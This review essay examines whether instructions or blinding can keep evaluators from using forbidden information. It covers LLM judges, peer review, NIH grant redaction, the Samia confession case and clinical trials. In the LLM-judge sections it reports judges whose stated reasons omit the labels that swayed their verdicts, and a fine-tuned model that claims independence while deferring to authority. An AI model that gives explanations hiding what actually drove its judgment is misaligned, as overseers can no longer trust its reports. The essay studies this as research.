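The warning did much better on real data. A company's compliance system classifies marketing campaign messages as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 219 messages that the company's original classifier had sorted correctly, according to human labels, and had GPT-4.1 classify them again. They compared its accuracy with no label in the prompt to its accuracy with a wrong label presented as the earlier verdict.

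| Prompt | Accuracy with no label | Accuracy with a wrong label | Change (points) | Correct verdicts that switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.26% | 68.49% | −7.76 | 17 of 167 |
| Chain of thought | 68.04% | 62.56% | −5.48 | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.43% | 74.43% | 0.00 | 7 of 163 |

The wrong label lowered the judge's accuracy by 7.76 points with the plain prompt but didn't change it with the warning. The improvement is statistically significant, although the interval around the zero estimate runs from −5.0 to +4.6 points. With the warning, the judge got only four fewer messages right than with the plain prompt and no label. Some verdicts still changed even though accuracy didn't. Seven messages that the judge had classified correctly switched to the wrong label, so at least seven others must have switched from wrong to right.

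The warning worked less well on the remaining 222 messages, which the original classifier had got wrong. Here the earlier label was the classifier's actual mistake. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it couldn't see the label and 11.3% when it could. With the warning, it corrected 29.7% and 22.5%. The label still had an effect, though a smaller one, and the warning's general benefit offset it. A classifier's actual mistake is probably more misleading than a wrong label chosen at random, which may be why the warning worked better against the random labels.

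### Other tests of instructions

Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that prompts against discrimination worked in the simple scenarios that Christian and Mazor later adapted, but such prompts have since failed in more realistic hiring tests. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a survey of six cognitive biases by Sumita and colleagues, which found awareness prompts effective. These prompts tell the model about the bias it is likely to show. Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite Lou and Sun, who found that telling GPT-4 and Gemini to ignore an anchor did not fully remove its effect on their estimates. These findings are compatible, since an instruction can reduce an effect without removing it, as Sklansky said of jurors.

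The same prompt can also help one model and harm another. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models questions with two possible answers and added a claim favoring one answer, such as that 90% of people choose it. When the claim supported the wrong answer, the smaller model stuck to its original choice 58.0% of the time, and a debiasing prompt from earlier work raised this to 75.4%. The prompt slightly lowered the larger model's figure, from 63.6% to 61.4%.

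On a separate set of questions, the prompt cut the larger model's accuracy from 66.2% to 40.9% even when there was no claim to resist. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had started to reject helpful and harmful signals alike, but these questions contained neither. The accuracy was also below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps with the format of the model's replies.

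Some prompts ask for care or impartiality in general without naming anything to disregard. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested three such prompts on a task previously given to Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The experimenters varied only the order of the evidence and whether the model was also asked for a rating halfway through. Both changes affected the final rating, although neither should have.

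| Who rated, and how often | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, once | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, twice | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, once | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, twice | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, once | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, twice | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own halfway rating, but simple anchoring doesn't fit these figures well. The model's rating after reading only the exonerating evidence was presumably low, so anchoring on it should have lowered the final rating. Instead, the final rating rose from 4.77 to 6.04.

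Each of the three prompts gave the model one instruction: to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. None of them removed the effect of order in either model. The prompt to reason carefully reduced it by 0.32 points in GPT-4o, or about a fifth. The prompt about justification increased it by 0.39 points in GPT-5.2, roughly doubling it. Changing the model reduced the effect far more than changing the prompt did. Since the models were free to use all the evidence, the experiment doesn't show whether they would disregard a confession that a judge had excluded.

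### Information that is only partly forbidden

A grader often has a reference answer, which it should use to check an answer's content but not to reward a similar style, much as a court's limiting instruction tells jurors to use evidence for one purpose and not another. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which one was better and had a model rewrite the weaker one to imitate the reference's wording and structure, while keeping the weaker answer's faults. On the original pairs, seeing the reference raised the accuracy of one judge, DeepSeek-V3, from 69.2% to 74.0%. On the rewritten pairs, it lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 points and that of DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, from 64.3% to 59.8%.

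The effect was larger in mathematics. When flawed solutions to olympiad problems imitated the style of the official solution, GPT-4o-mini missed 55% of the errors it had previously found, compared with 8% when the solutions were unaltered.

Li and colleagues give one example in which the prompt warned that the reference might contain errors and the judge still compared the text with it point by point, but they did not measure whether such warnings help. The example is weak evidence because the scoring criteria listed some departures from the reference as faults, so the task partly required the comparison. A judge that scored all the criteria at once never found more than about 15 of the 20 flaws in a dialogue. Scoring each criterion separately looked more promising because it removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two flaws even in dialogues that had none.

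Sometimes the information a judge must disregard is its own knowledge. A company may want a judge to mark answers against its current price list, even if the model learned different prices in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the correct reference answer to a question with a wrong one. The judge's task was to accept an answer that matched the reference and reject one that didn't, regardless of which answer was true. The table gives the judges' accuracy on science questions, where the false reference was another answer of the same type from the dataset.

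| Judge model | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the answers matched the reference and half didn't, so a judge that guessed would score about 50%, and one that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score zero. Llama scored 36.2%, so it followed its own knowledge more often than the reference. Lee and colleagues report that chain of thought, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Blinding doesn't help either, because the knowledge is in the model's weights, not in the prompt.

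GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, and the reasoning version of Qwen did much better than the ordinary one. Together with the smaller order effect in GPT-5.2, this suggests that newer models may be better at following instructions. Li and colleagues, however, found that a reference misled reasoning models more easily than ordinary ones. Reasoning models may give more weight to the reference, which would explain both results, since this helps when the task is to follow the reference and hurts when an answer merely imitates it. The newest judge in these experiments is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so they do not show how models released in 2026 behave.

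### Do stated reasons reveal the influence?

Judge models usually explain their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) tested how well these explanations reveal whether forbidden information played a part. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked each judge to pick the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. The researchers added an invented label to each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels.

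If the labels have no influence, the judge should pick the first text equally often whichever label it has. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, GPT-4o picked the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. The table gives the lowest and highest shifts among the six judges in the 2026 study. A positive figure means the judge favoured the label named first.

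| Labels | Shift, factual answers (points) | Shift, stories (points) | Reasons that mention the label, factual answers | Reasons that mention the label, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | 13 to 37 | 9 to 71 | 0–57% | 0–5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | 14 to 51 | 8 to 74 | 2.5–76% | 1.5–13% |
| Human or AI author | 6 to 21 | 7 to 45 | 0–2% | 0–1.5% |
| Old or young author | 7 to 21 | 7 to 31 | 0–8% | 0% |
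| Black or white author | −3 to 5 | 0 to 8 | 0–46% | 0–4% |
| Male or female author | −5 to 4 | −6 to 2 | 0% | 0% |

These shifts understate how many verdicts changed. If the new labels changed 35 of 100 verdicts in one direction and 5 in the other, the shift would be 30 points even though 40 verdicts had changed. Some of the influence is defensible, since a science explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025. Claude-3-Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, showed a 71-point preference for newer stories, which is harder to defend. Marioriyad and colleagues did not tell the judges to ignore the labels, so their results do not show how well such an instruction would have worked.

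The gender and ethnicity labels had little or no effect, and with 100 pairs, differences of a few points could easily be chance. Judge models may still respond to race and gender in other tasks, since Christian and Mazor found large shifts when models made decisions about people instead of choosing between texts.

The judges' explanations did not reliably reveal these influences. Claude-3-Haiku never mentioned the date when explaining its choices between stories. Four of the six judges never mentioned it for factual answers either, although it shifted their choices by 13 to 37 points. Judges tend to justify their choices by the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text rather than by the labels.

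Models also mention information that has little or no effect on their choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, but the label shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in 25%, and its choices did not shift. Counting mentions would therefore have overstated the influence of ethnicity and missed most of the influence of age.

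An explanation can still show whether a verdict has good grounds. If a judge says that an answer confuses speed with acceleration, a reader can check whether it does. But even a correct criticism may not have decided the verdict, because the judge might have found a different fault if the labels had been swapped. An explanation that openly relies on forbidden information is a reason to investigate, but one that doesn't mention the information gives almost no evidence of whether the judge used it. The way to find out is to change or remove the information and run the judge again.

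### Why instructions fall short

Researchers know little about what happens inside a judge model when an instruction fails. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who traced anchoring in numerical estimates to the model's shallow layers, which process the input first, and found that it resisted the usual remedies. If judge models work the same way, the anchor has already altered the activations by the time they reach the later layers, so an instruction that takes effect there has to cancel the anchor's influence instead of preventing it. To cancel it exactly, the model would have to represent how large the influence was. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured only the probabilities of the judges' outputs, so their results can't confirm this account.

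The judges that Lee and colleagues tested seem instead to have failed because the reference contradicted what they had learned. They could evidently carry out the task, since they graded almost as accurately as with the original reference when the replacement agreed with the answer the model itself would have given. The failures were also worse when the false reference was a famous name, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one, presumably because the model has stronger associations with famous people and so more knowledge that contradicts the reference. Similarly, the mock jurors set aside an inaudible recording but not an illegal one. In both cases, the forbidden information was hardest to disregard when it seemed most reliable.

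Wang and colleagues describe another pattern, in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. One model correctly reasoned that clocks on a fast spaceship appear from Earth to run slow, then deferred to an "authoritative analysis" that recommended the opposite answer. Wang and colleagues report this pattern in most of the cases where a cue misled a model. Their evidence is the model's written reasoning, which may leave out other influences, as the stated reasons of judge models do.

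### Training a model to disregard cues

An instruction to disregard something applies only when it is in the prompt. Training can build the same rule into a model's weights, so that the prompt doesn't need to include it. Wang and colleagues propose doing this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model answers questions that come with a claim about what most people choose. The claim supports the right answer in half of the questions and a wrong answer in the other half, so it doesn't help the model find the right answer.

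The reward has two main parts. A right answer earns 1 point. If the claim is false, the model earns a bonus *g* for resisting it and pays a penalty *g* for following it. If the claim is true, the model earns no bonus for agreeing but pays a penalty *c* for a wrong answer. Suppose that there are two options and the claim is right half the time. The average rewards are then:

- always following the claim: (1 − *g*)/2
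- always opposing the claim: (1 + *g* − *c*)/2
- always giving the right answer: 1 + *g*/2

A model earns the most reward when it can work out the answer, which encourages it to work on the question itself. Wang and colleagues say that the best policy is to ignore the claim. This is true when the model can work out the answer, but when it can't, following and opposing the claim earn equal reward only if *c* is exactly twice *g*. If *c* is smaller, the reward slightly favours opposing the claim.

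The balance of true and false claims in the training questions matters for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on false claims, it became very good at resisting them but overcorrected, as some of the mock jurors did, and began to reject true claims too. When the claim was right, the model kept its original answer in 71.2% of cases, down from 90.4%.

The next table shows the accuracy of the larger Qwen3 model on new subjects. It includes ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. The training used only claims about majority opinion, so the other two cues test whether its effect generalizes.

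| Cue in the question | Untrained | Debiasing prompt | Fine-tuning on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority supports the wrong answer | 70.1% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Authority supports the wrong answer | 73.1% | 65.6% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Distracting information | 45.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

Part of the gain comes from the model getting better at the questions, since its accuracy also rose without a cue. The fairer measure is the accuracy it loses when a cue appears. This loss fell from 6.9 points to 1.1 for majority opinion and disappeared for distracting information, but it grew from 3.9 points to 8.8 for authority. Wang and colleagues count authority among the cues to which the training transferred, because the model kept its original answer somewhat more often (in 72.9% of cases, up from 68.5%), but the transfer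 is doubtful when measured by accuracy.

The training did not help with a different kind of bias, the tendency to favour whichever option comes first. When the right answer came second, the model chose it in 40.9% of cases, down from 47.7% before training. Even with majority opinion, the cue it had trained on, the model changed its answer in a fifth of cases when the claim was false.

Even so, training worked better than a prompt or a bigger model. When the majority was wrong, the trained model reached 83.3%, compared with 75.2% for Qwen3-14B, which has more than three times as many parameters but no special training.

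Wang and colleagues read 50 samples of reasoning from each version of the model. After fine-tuning on examples, 89% of the samples contained statements about thinking independently, but only 12% brought in relevant knowledge. In the question about clocks on a spaceship, the fine-tuned model wrote that it should not let authority influence its judgment, did no physics, and chose the answer that the authority recommended. After reinforcement learning, 72% of the samples contained such statements and 87% brought in relevant knowledge. A judge's statement that it has disregarded something is therefore not evidence that it has.

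These experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions. The reward requires knowing the right answer to every training question and attaching the cue equally often to right and wrong answers. Both are easy with exam questions but much harder with application essays, where the only available standard is the judgment of other readers, who may have seen the forbidden information.

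## Does hiding information from human evaluators work?

Blinding avoids the trouble jurors have following instructions, but only if the information stays hidden. Much of the evidence comes from academic peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers and grant applications. Single-blind review hides only the reviewers' names, while double-blind (or double-anonymous) review also hides the authors' names.

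### Reviewers who see names and reviewers who don't

The organisers of WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review and were thinking of switching to double-blind. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin ran an experiment to help decide, reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017). They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups and assigned two reviewers from each group to nearly every one of the 500 papers. The papers carried no names, but the reviewing website showed one group the authors and their institutions.

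Tomkins and colleagues used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then tested whether reviewers who saw the names favoured some papers more than that quality would predict. The table gives the change in the odds that a reviewer who saw the names recommended acceptance, with intervals converted from the study's coefficients.

| Feature of the paper | Papers | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
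|---|---|---|---|
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| Famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Author at a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| At least one female author | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

These are large effects. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review would have a 41% chance if it had an author at one of the four companies. The effect for female authors was not statistically significant, but it became significant when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with results from six other experiments. Average scores hardly differed between the two groups of reviewers, so seeing the names changed which papers reviewers favoured without making them more generous overall.

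Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers bid to review before the conference assigned them. Reviewers who could see the names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who could not, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. Part of the difference in scores may therefore arise because some reviewers chose papers by authors they already admired.

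The measure of quality is also noisy, because two blinded reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was only 0.38). If Google's papers really are better than most, a Google paper is probably better than another paper with the same blind score, because it is more likely to have been unlucky with its reviewers. A completely unbiased reviewer would then tend to prefer the Google paper, and the analysis would count this as bias. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh made this criticism in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019). It doesn't show that the reviewers were fair, but it makes the effect sizes in the table less certain.

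### One manuscript under different names

Sending out a single manuscript under different names avoids this problem, because its quality can't vary. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice* with a paper by two of the team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his former student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua had 42. The team invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper, in invitations that named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. According to *Pandora's Box*, a short account of the experiment, 38.5% agreed when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's.

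People who agree to review a laureate's paper may differ from those who agree to review a stranger's. To avoid this problem, the experimenters took reviewers who had accepted an invitation that didn't name an author and randomly assigned each of them one of the three versions of the paper.

| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Laureate only | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Novice only | 65% |

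The anonymous version provides a blind baseline, which most studies of bias lack. Compared with that baseline, the laureate's name helped by 25 percentage points and the novice's name hurt by 17. Comparing only the two names would have revealed the 42-point gap, but not that the novice would have done better with no name.

This is about as large as any effect in the literature, but it comes from one finance paper and an extreme contrast in fame. The names could also have suggested differences in age, nationality or race. Weaker signals seem to matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the status of the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either made a difference. Raters of a short abstract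 also have less at stake than reviewers of a full paper.

Tomkins and colleagues describe two other experiments that also used prestige. In one, Okike and colleagues wrote up a fictitious study of communication in operating theatres and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as authors. Of the 119 people who reviewed it for an orthopaedics journal, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable.

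The other experiment is better known but provides weaker evidence. Peters and Ceci took 12 published papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals with invented author names and obscure, invented affiliations. Three were recognised, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci resubmitted none of the papers under the original names, and the journals could have rejected several of them anyway. When the NIPS machine learning conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers that the first had accepted.

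### Grant applications with the names removed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran the largest test of blinding in grant review after a 2011 study found that Black applicants were 55% as likely as white applicants to win an award. The test, reported in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), used 1,200 real applications from earlier years, 400 led by Black scientists and 800 by white scientists. Of the white scientists' applications, 400 matched the Black scientists' on earlier scores, field, career stage and other features, and the other 400 were a random sample.

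Staff removed names, institutions and other clues from a copy of each application. Three new reviewers then scored the original and three others scored the redacted copy, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Applications | Original | Redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 4.13 | 4.17 | +0.04 |
| White applicants, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | +0.16 |
| White applicants, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.25 |

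Redaction roughly halved the gap between Black and white applicants by making white applicants' scores worse. Black applicants' scores barely changed. Nakamura and colleagues preregistered one main test, of whether redaction affected the matched groups differently, and the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The same test with the random sample was significant. They put more weight on the similar pattern in both comparisons than on which one was significant. That is reasonable, but the comparisons are not independent because both use the same 400 Black applicants.

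It is also odd that the matched groups differed on the original applications, since their earlier scores were almost identical. The likely reason is regression to the mean. White applicants scored better on average, so matching them to Black applicants meant choosing many with below-average scores. Some of those had been unlucky with their first reviewers and did better with new ones.

One possible reason the applications looked worse without names is a halo effect, in which a good reputation makes reviewers rate everything else more highly. In that case, blinding removed an unfair advantage. Alternatively, blinding may have removed information that reviewers needed. The applicants had expected reviewers to know who they were, so a leading user of a technique might have left out details that the name made unnecessary. NIH rules at the time also told reviewers to score the investigator and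 the research environment, so identity was partly legitimate evidence.

The redacted score therefore measures how a reviewer judges an application written for reviewers who would see the applicant's name, so it isn't a clean baseline for blind review. If lost context explains the result, the effect should fade once applicants know their names will be hidden and write accordingly, whereas a halo effect would leave a lasting benefit. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

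In a smaller study, researchers replaced the names on grant applications with ones that readers would associate with white or Black applicants, and found "little to no race or gender bias" in the initial scores. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that they did not systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the study's purpose. The NIH reviewers were even more likely to guess, because their invitation told them that the study was about anonymisation. Reviewers who suspect a test for racial bias may take more care than usual, which would make the bias look smaller.

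### Randomised trials at journals

WSDM and the NIH each had the same work reviewed both ways. In the late 1980s, Rebecca Blank instead randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review and followed them to a decision. Hiding the authors' identities made reviewers more critical on average. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at mid-ranking institutions, foreign authors and those outside universities did better when reviewers knew who they were, while authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well either way. Women did slightly better under double-blind review, but the difference could have been due to chance.

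The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a larger trial with 3,689 manuscripts, which Fox, Meyer and Aimé reported in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions at an ecology journal* (2023). Reviewers again gave lower ratings when they couldn't see the authors' names, and editors were less likely to invite a revision. Authors from richer countries and countries with higher English proficiency gained most from having their names shown. Hiding the names did not noticeably change how women's papers fared compared with men's.

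The results on gender are mostly null in individual experiments, while those on prestige and country are more consistent. At both *Functional Ecology* and the NIH, blinding narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the favoured group's scores rather than raising everyone else's. That can still help the others, because journals have limited space and funders have limited money, so an applicant's rank matters more than the score itself.

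### Before-and-after comparisons

Many of the best-known claims for blinding come from before-and-after comparisons at institutions that adopted it. When the journal *Behavioral Ecology* adopted double-blind review in 2001, the share of papers with a female first author rose. But critics pointed out that it also rose over a similar period at comparable journals that had not switched. The database conference SIGMOD switched in the same year. One analysis found no change in the success of senior authors there, but another, using the same data and a more standard test, found that there was a change.

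The Hubble Space Telescope is the most cited example. Many more astronomers want to use it than can. For years, proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women. In 2018 the institute that runs the telescope removed names from proposals. Strolger and Natarajan, in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (2019), report that women then did better than men for the first time, with a success rate of 8.7% compared with 8.0% for men.

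Anonymity may well have closed the gap between women and men, but one round isn't enough to show that it did. Women succeeded with 12 of 138 proposals and men with 28 of 351, so with one fewer success the women's rate would have equalled the men's. The institute also placed observers in the panels to stop reviewers from discussing who the applicants might be, and the pool of applicants changes from year to year.

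Comparisons between institutions have a similar weakness. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* analysed 21,535 articles from 71 leading computer science conferences and found that single-blind conferences published fewer papers by people new to the conference, after accounting for each conference's size, age and reputation. But a conference that wants new people might also be more likely to choose double-blind review, in which case the effect of the organisers' other efforts would be mistaken for an effect of blinding.

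### How often do reviewers guess the authors?

Double-blind review achieves little if reviewers can usually identify the authors. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017, *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*) asked reviewers at three software and programming conferences in 2016 to name the authors if they could. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic were more willing to guess but no more likely to be right.

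Anonymity looks weaker when measured per paper than per review. If each of three reviewers has a 10% to 26% chance of identifying an author, the chance that at least one does is 27% to 59%. The true figure is probably lower, because correct guesses cluster on the most recognisable papers, but a reviewer who identifies an author can tell the others in discussion.

The NIH reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of redacted reviews, named the wrong one in 6.1% and made no guess in the rest. When they did guess, they were right almost four times out of five. Staff had spent 4 to 12 hours redacting and checking each application, or between 4,800 and 14,400 hours for the whole set.

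Reviewers can also recover part of an identity without knowing the name. They guessed that the applicant was Black for 58% of Black applicants when they saw the original application and 28% when they saw the redacted one. They made the same guess for 2% of white applicants with either version. Redaction removed about half of the signal. Nakamura and colleagues also report that reviewers of redacted applications correctly identified the applicant's race 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could detect race, since most of the applicants were white and reviewers usually guessed "white". Excluding the reviews that had correctly named the applicant did not appreciably change the main results.

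Preprints, papers that authors post online before or during review, have made anonymity easier to break because a reviewer can find the authors by searching for the title. In an anonymous survey of reviewers at two conferences, 36% at one and 42% at the other admitted searching for a paper they were reviewing (Rastogi et al., *To ArXiv or Not to ArXiv*, 2022). Some conferences used to forbid authors from posting or publicising preprints around the time of review. The Association for Computational Linguistics dropped its ban in 2024, so anonymity there depends more on reviewers choosing not to look.

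Software can help reviewers who want to identify a paper's authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite early work by Hill and Provost in which a program identified authors with 40% to 50% accuracy, rising to 80% for those with at least 100 published papers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) finds that language models can pick up signals of identity even for less visible authors, from the way they frame problems. It also finds that the protection from blinding varies by field, and calls double-blind review "a probabilistic safeguard rather than a guarantee of anonymity".

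Blinding that fails for a quarter of reviews still protects the rest. The failures matter for fairness, though, because famous authors are easier to recognise and may keep their advantage while everyone else becomes anonymous. Some critics conclude that blinding isn't worth the effort. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes one who calls it "review theater", a visible gesture that institutions make in place of harder changes, such as recruiting reviewers who resemble the people submitting papers. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain.

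### Redacted confessions

Courts face a harder version of the problem, because they often need to hide part of a statement and use the rest. Suppose the police arrest two people for a robbery and one confesses, saying they did it together. The confession is good evidence against the person who made it. But if that person refuses to testify, the other defendant's lawyer can't cross-examine them about it, and the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them.

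American courts used to try codefendants together when one had confessed, and tell the jury to use the confession only against the person who made it. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that this instruction was not enough. The confession in that case named George Bruton as an accomplice. *Confrontation and Codefendant Confessions* quotes the Court as saying that the confession's effect "cannot be wiped from the brains of the jurors". Prosecutors then had to hold separate trials, give up the confession or edit it.

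Two later cases concerned edited confessions. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the confession left out any sign of Clarissa Marsh's involvement, and became damaging only when jurors combined it with evidence that came later in the trial. The Court allowed it, with an instruction to the jury. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), the police officer who read out the confession said "deleted" wherever the defendant's name had been. The Court rejected this because a juror who wondered whose name was missing had only to look up at the defendant. It suggested the witness could have said "me and a few other guys".

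*Samia v. United States* (2023) fell between the two. Prosecutors said that Joseph Hunter had hired Adam Samia and Carl Stillwell to murder Catherine Lee, an estate agent in the Philippines, and that Samia had shot her in a van while Stillwell drove. Stillwell had told federal agents much the same. At the three men's trial, an agent testified that Stillwell had said "the other person" fired the gun, and the judge told jurors not to consider this against Samia. They convicted all three men, and Samia received a life sentence plus ten years.

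The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. In the majority opinion, published by FindLaw, Justice Clarence Thomas distinguished confessions that implicate a defendant directly from those that do so by inference. This confession did not name Samia, and the phrase "the other person" did not make the editing obvious, as a blank or "deleted" would have. The Court could therefore apply the usual legal presumption that jurors follow instructions. Thomas also pointed to a long history of courts admitting such confessions.

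The majority also had practical reasons. If the test were whether jurors could work out the name, judges would have to go through the prosecution's whole case before the trial to see what the jury might infer. Many would order separate trials, which cost more, put victims through a trial twice and can reach inconsistent verdicts. Further editing would also have been unfair to Stillwell. With no other person in the story, he would have seemed to be alone in the van with Lee, and jurors might have concluded that he shot her.

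Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the replacement did not hide who was meant. The jurors knew that there were three defendants and that one of them had only done the hiring. The prosecutor had also told them in his opening statement that Samia fired from a van that Stillwell was driving. They could therefore identify "the other person" immediately, without any later evidence, so Kagan thought the case was like *Gray* rather than *Richardson*. She gave the example of a man and a woman tried together for robbery. Under the new rule, the man's confession that "a woman and I" committed the robbery would be admissible, even though everyone would know which woman he meant.

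The justices disagree over whether to judge a redaction by its wording or by its effect on the people who hear it. The majority's test is easier to apply, but under it courts can approve a redaction that conceals nothing. The only safeguard left is then the instruction to jurors, which *Bruton* held is not enough. *You Should See "The Other Person"*, a law review comment, says that the majority's decision "dramatically limited" the right to confront one's accusers. Thomas's strongest reply is the point about Stillwell, because it shows that a more thorough redaction can mislead jurors as well as hide information from them.

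*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) measures how jurors read these phrases, using a survey that law professor Hayley Stillwell ran with about 1,200 American adults. Each participant read that George and William were on trial together for robbery and that George had confessed, in one of four wordings. George said that he did it with William, with "the other person" or with "[blank]", or made a remark that implicated William only in combination with later testimony. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty.

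The published averages combine the wordings in pairs and divide participants by education. The averages for the blank and "the other person" together range from 5.8 to 6.8, with an overall average of about 6.3, so participants clearly saw through at least one of these redactions. Even if everyone had given the blank a 10, "the other person" would still have averaged about 2.6. The averages can't show whether "the other person" was less damaging than the blank, the distinction that decided *Samia*. They also can't show how either redaction compares with William's name, because the other pair, which averaged between 5.2 and 6.1, combines the name with the indirect remark.

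The survey made the inference easy because it involved only two defendants and instructed respondents to believe George. It also left out the judge's instruction not to use the confession against William. It therefore supports Kagan's account of what jurors understand, since it tests whether people can infer what was redacted, but it does not show whether they would then obey the instruction.

Harrington and Stillwell also asked language models to answer as if they were these participants. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the two redacted wordings an average below 2 in every education group, often reasoning that George had not mentioned William by name. Unlike the human participants, the model took the redaction at face value, so a court could not safely use such a model to check whether a redaction would work on a jury.

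### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long kept outcome assessors, the people who judge whether a patient has improved, from knowing which treatment each patient received. Two large analyses differ on how much this matters. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) covered 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, and found that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds by 36% on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020) compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. Across 46 meta-analyses of outcomes that involved an assessor's judgment, it found no average difference, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 and an interval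 from 0.86 to 1.18. The 2012 comparison is more direct because both kinds of assessor judged the same patients, but researchers may be most likely to use both kinds where they already expect bias. The 2020 analysis covers more ordinary trials, but trials that blind their assessors differ from those that don't in many other ways, and these differences could hide a real effect. Its interval is also wide enough to allow an average exaggeration of up to 14%.

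## Can information be hidden from an AI evaluator?

Blinding should work better on AI evaluators than on people. A human reviewer may recognise an author's project from a conference talk, or search for the title of an anonymous paper. An AI evaluator without internet access has only its prompt and what it learned in training, and software can easily edit the prompt before every run. Blinding still fails if the redaction misses something or the model can infer what was removed, and it can't remove anything the model learned in training.

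### Ignoring race and gender compared with not knowing them

Christian and Mazor tried instruction and blinding on the same models with the same 65 yes-or-no decisions described earlier. Each decision had eight versions that stated a race and gender and one blind version. "Yes" was always the answer the person would want.

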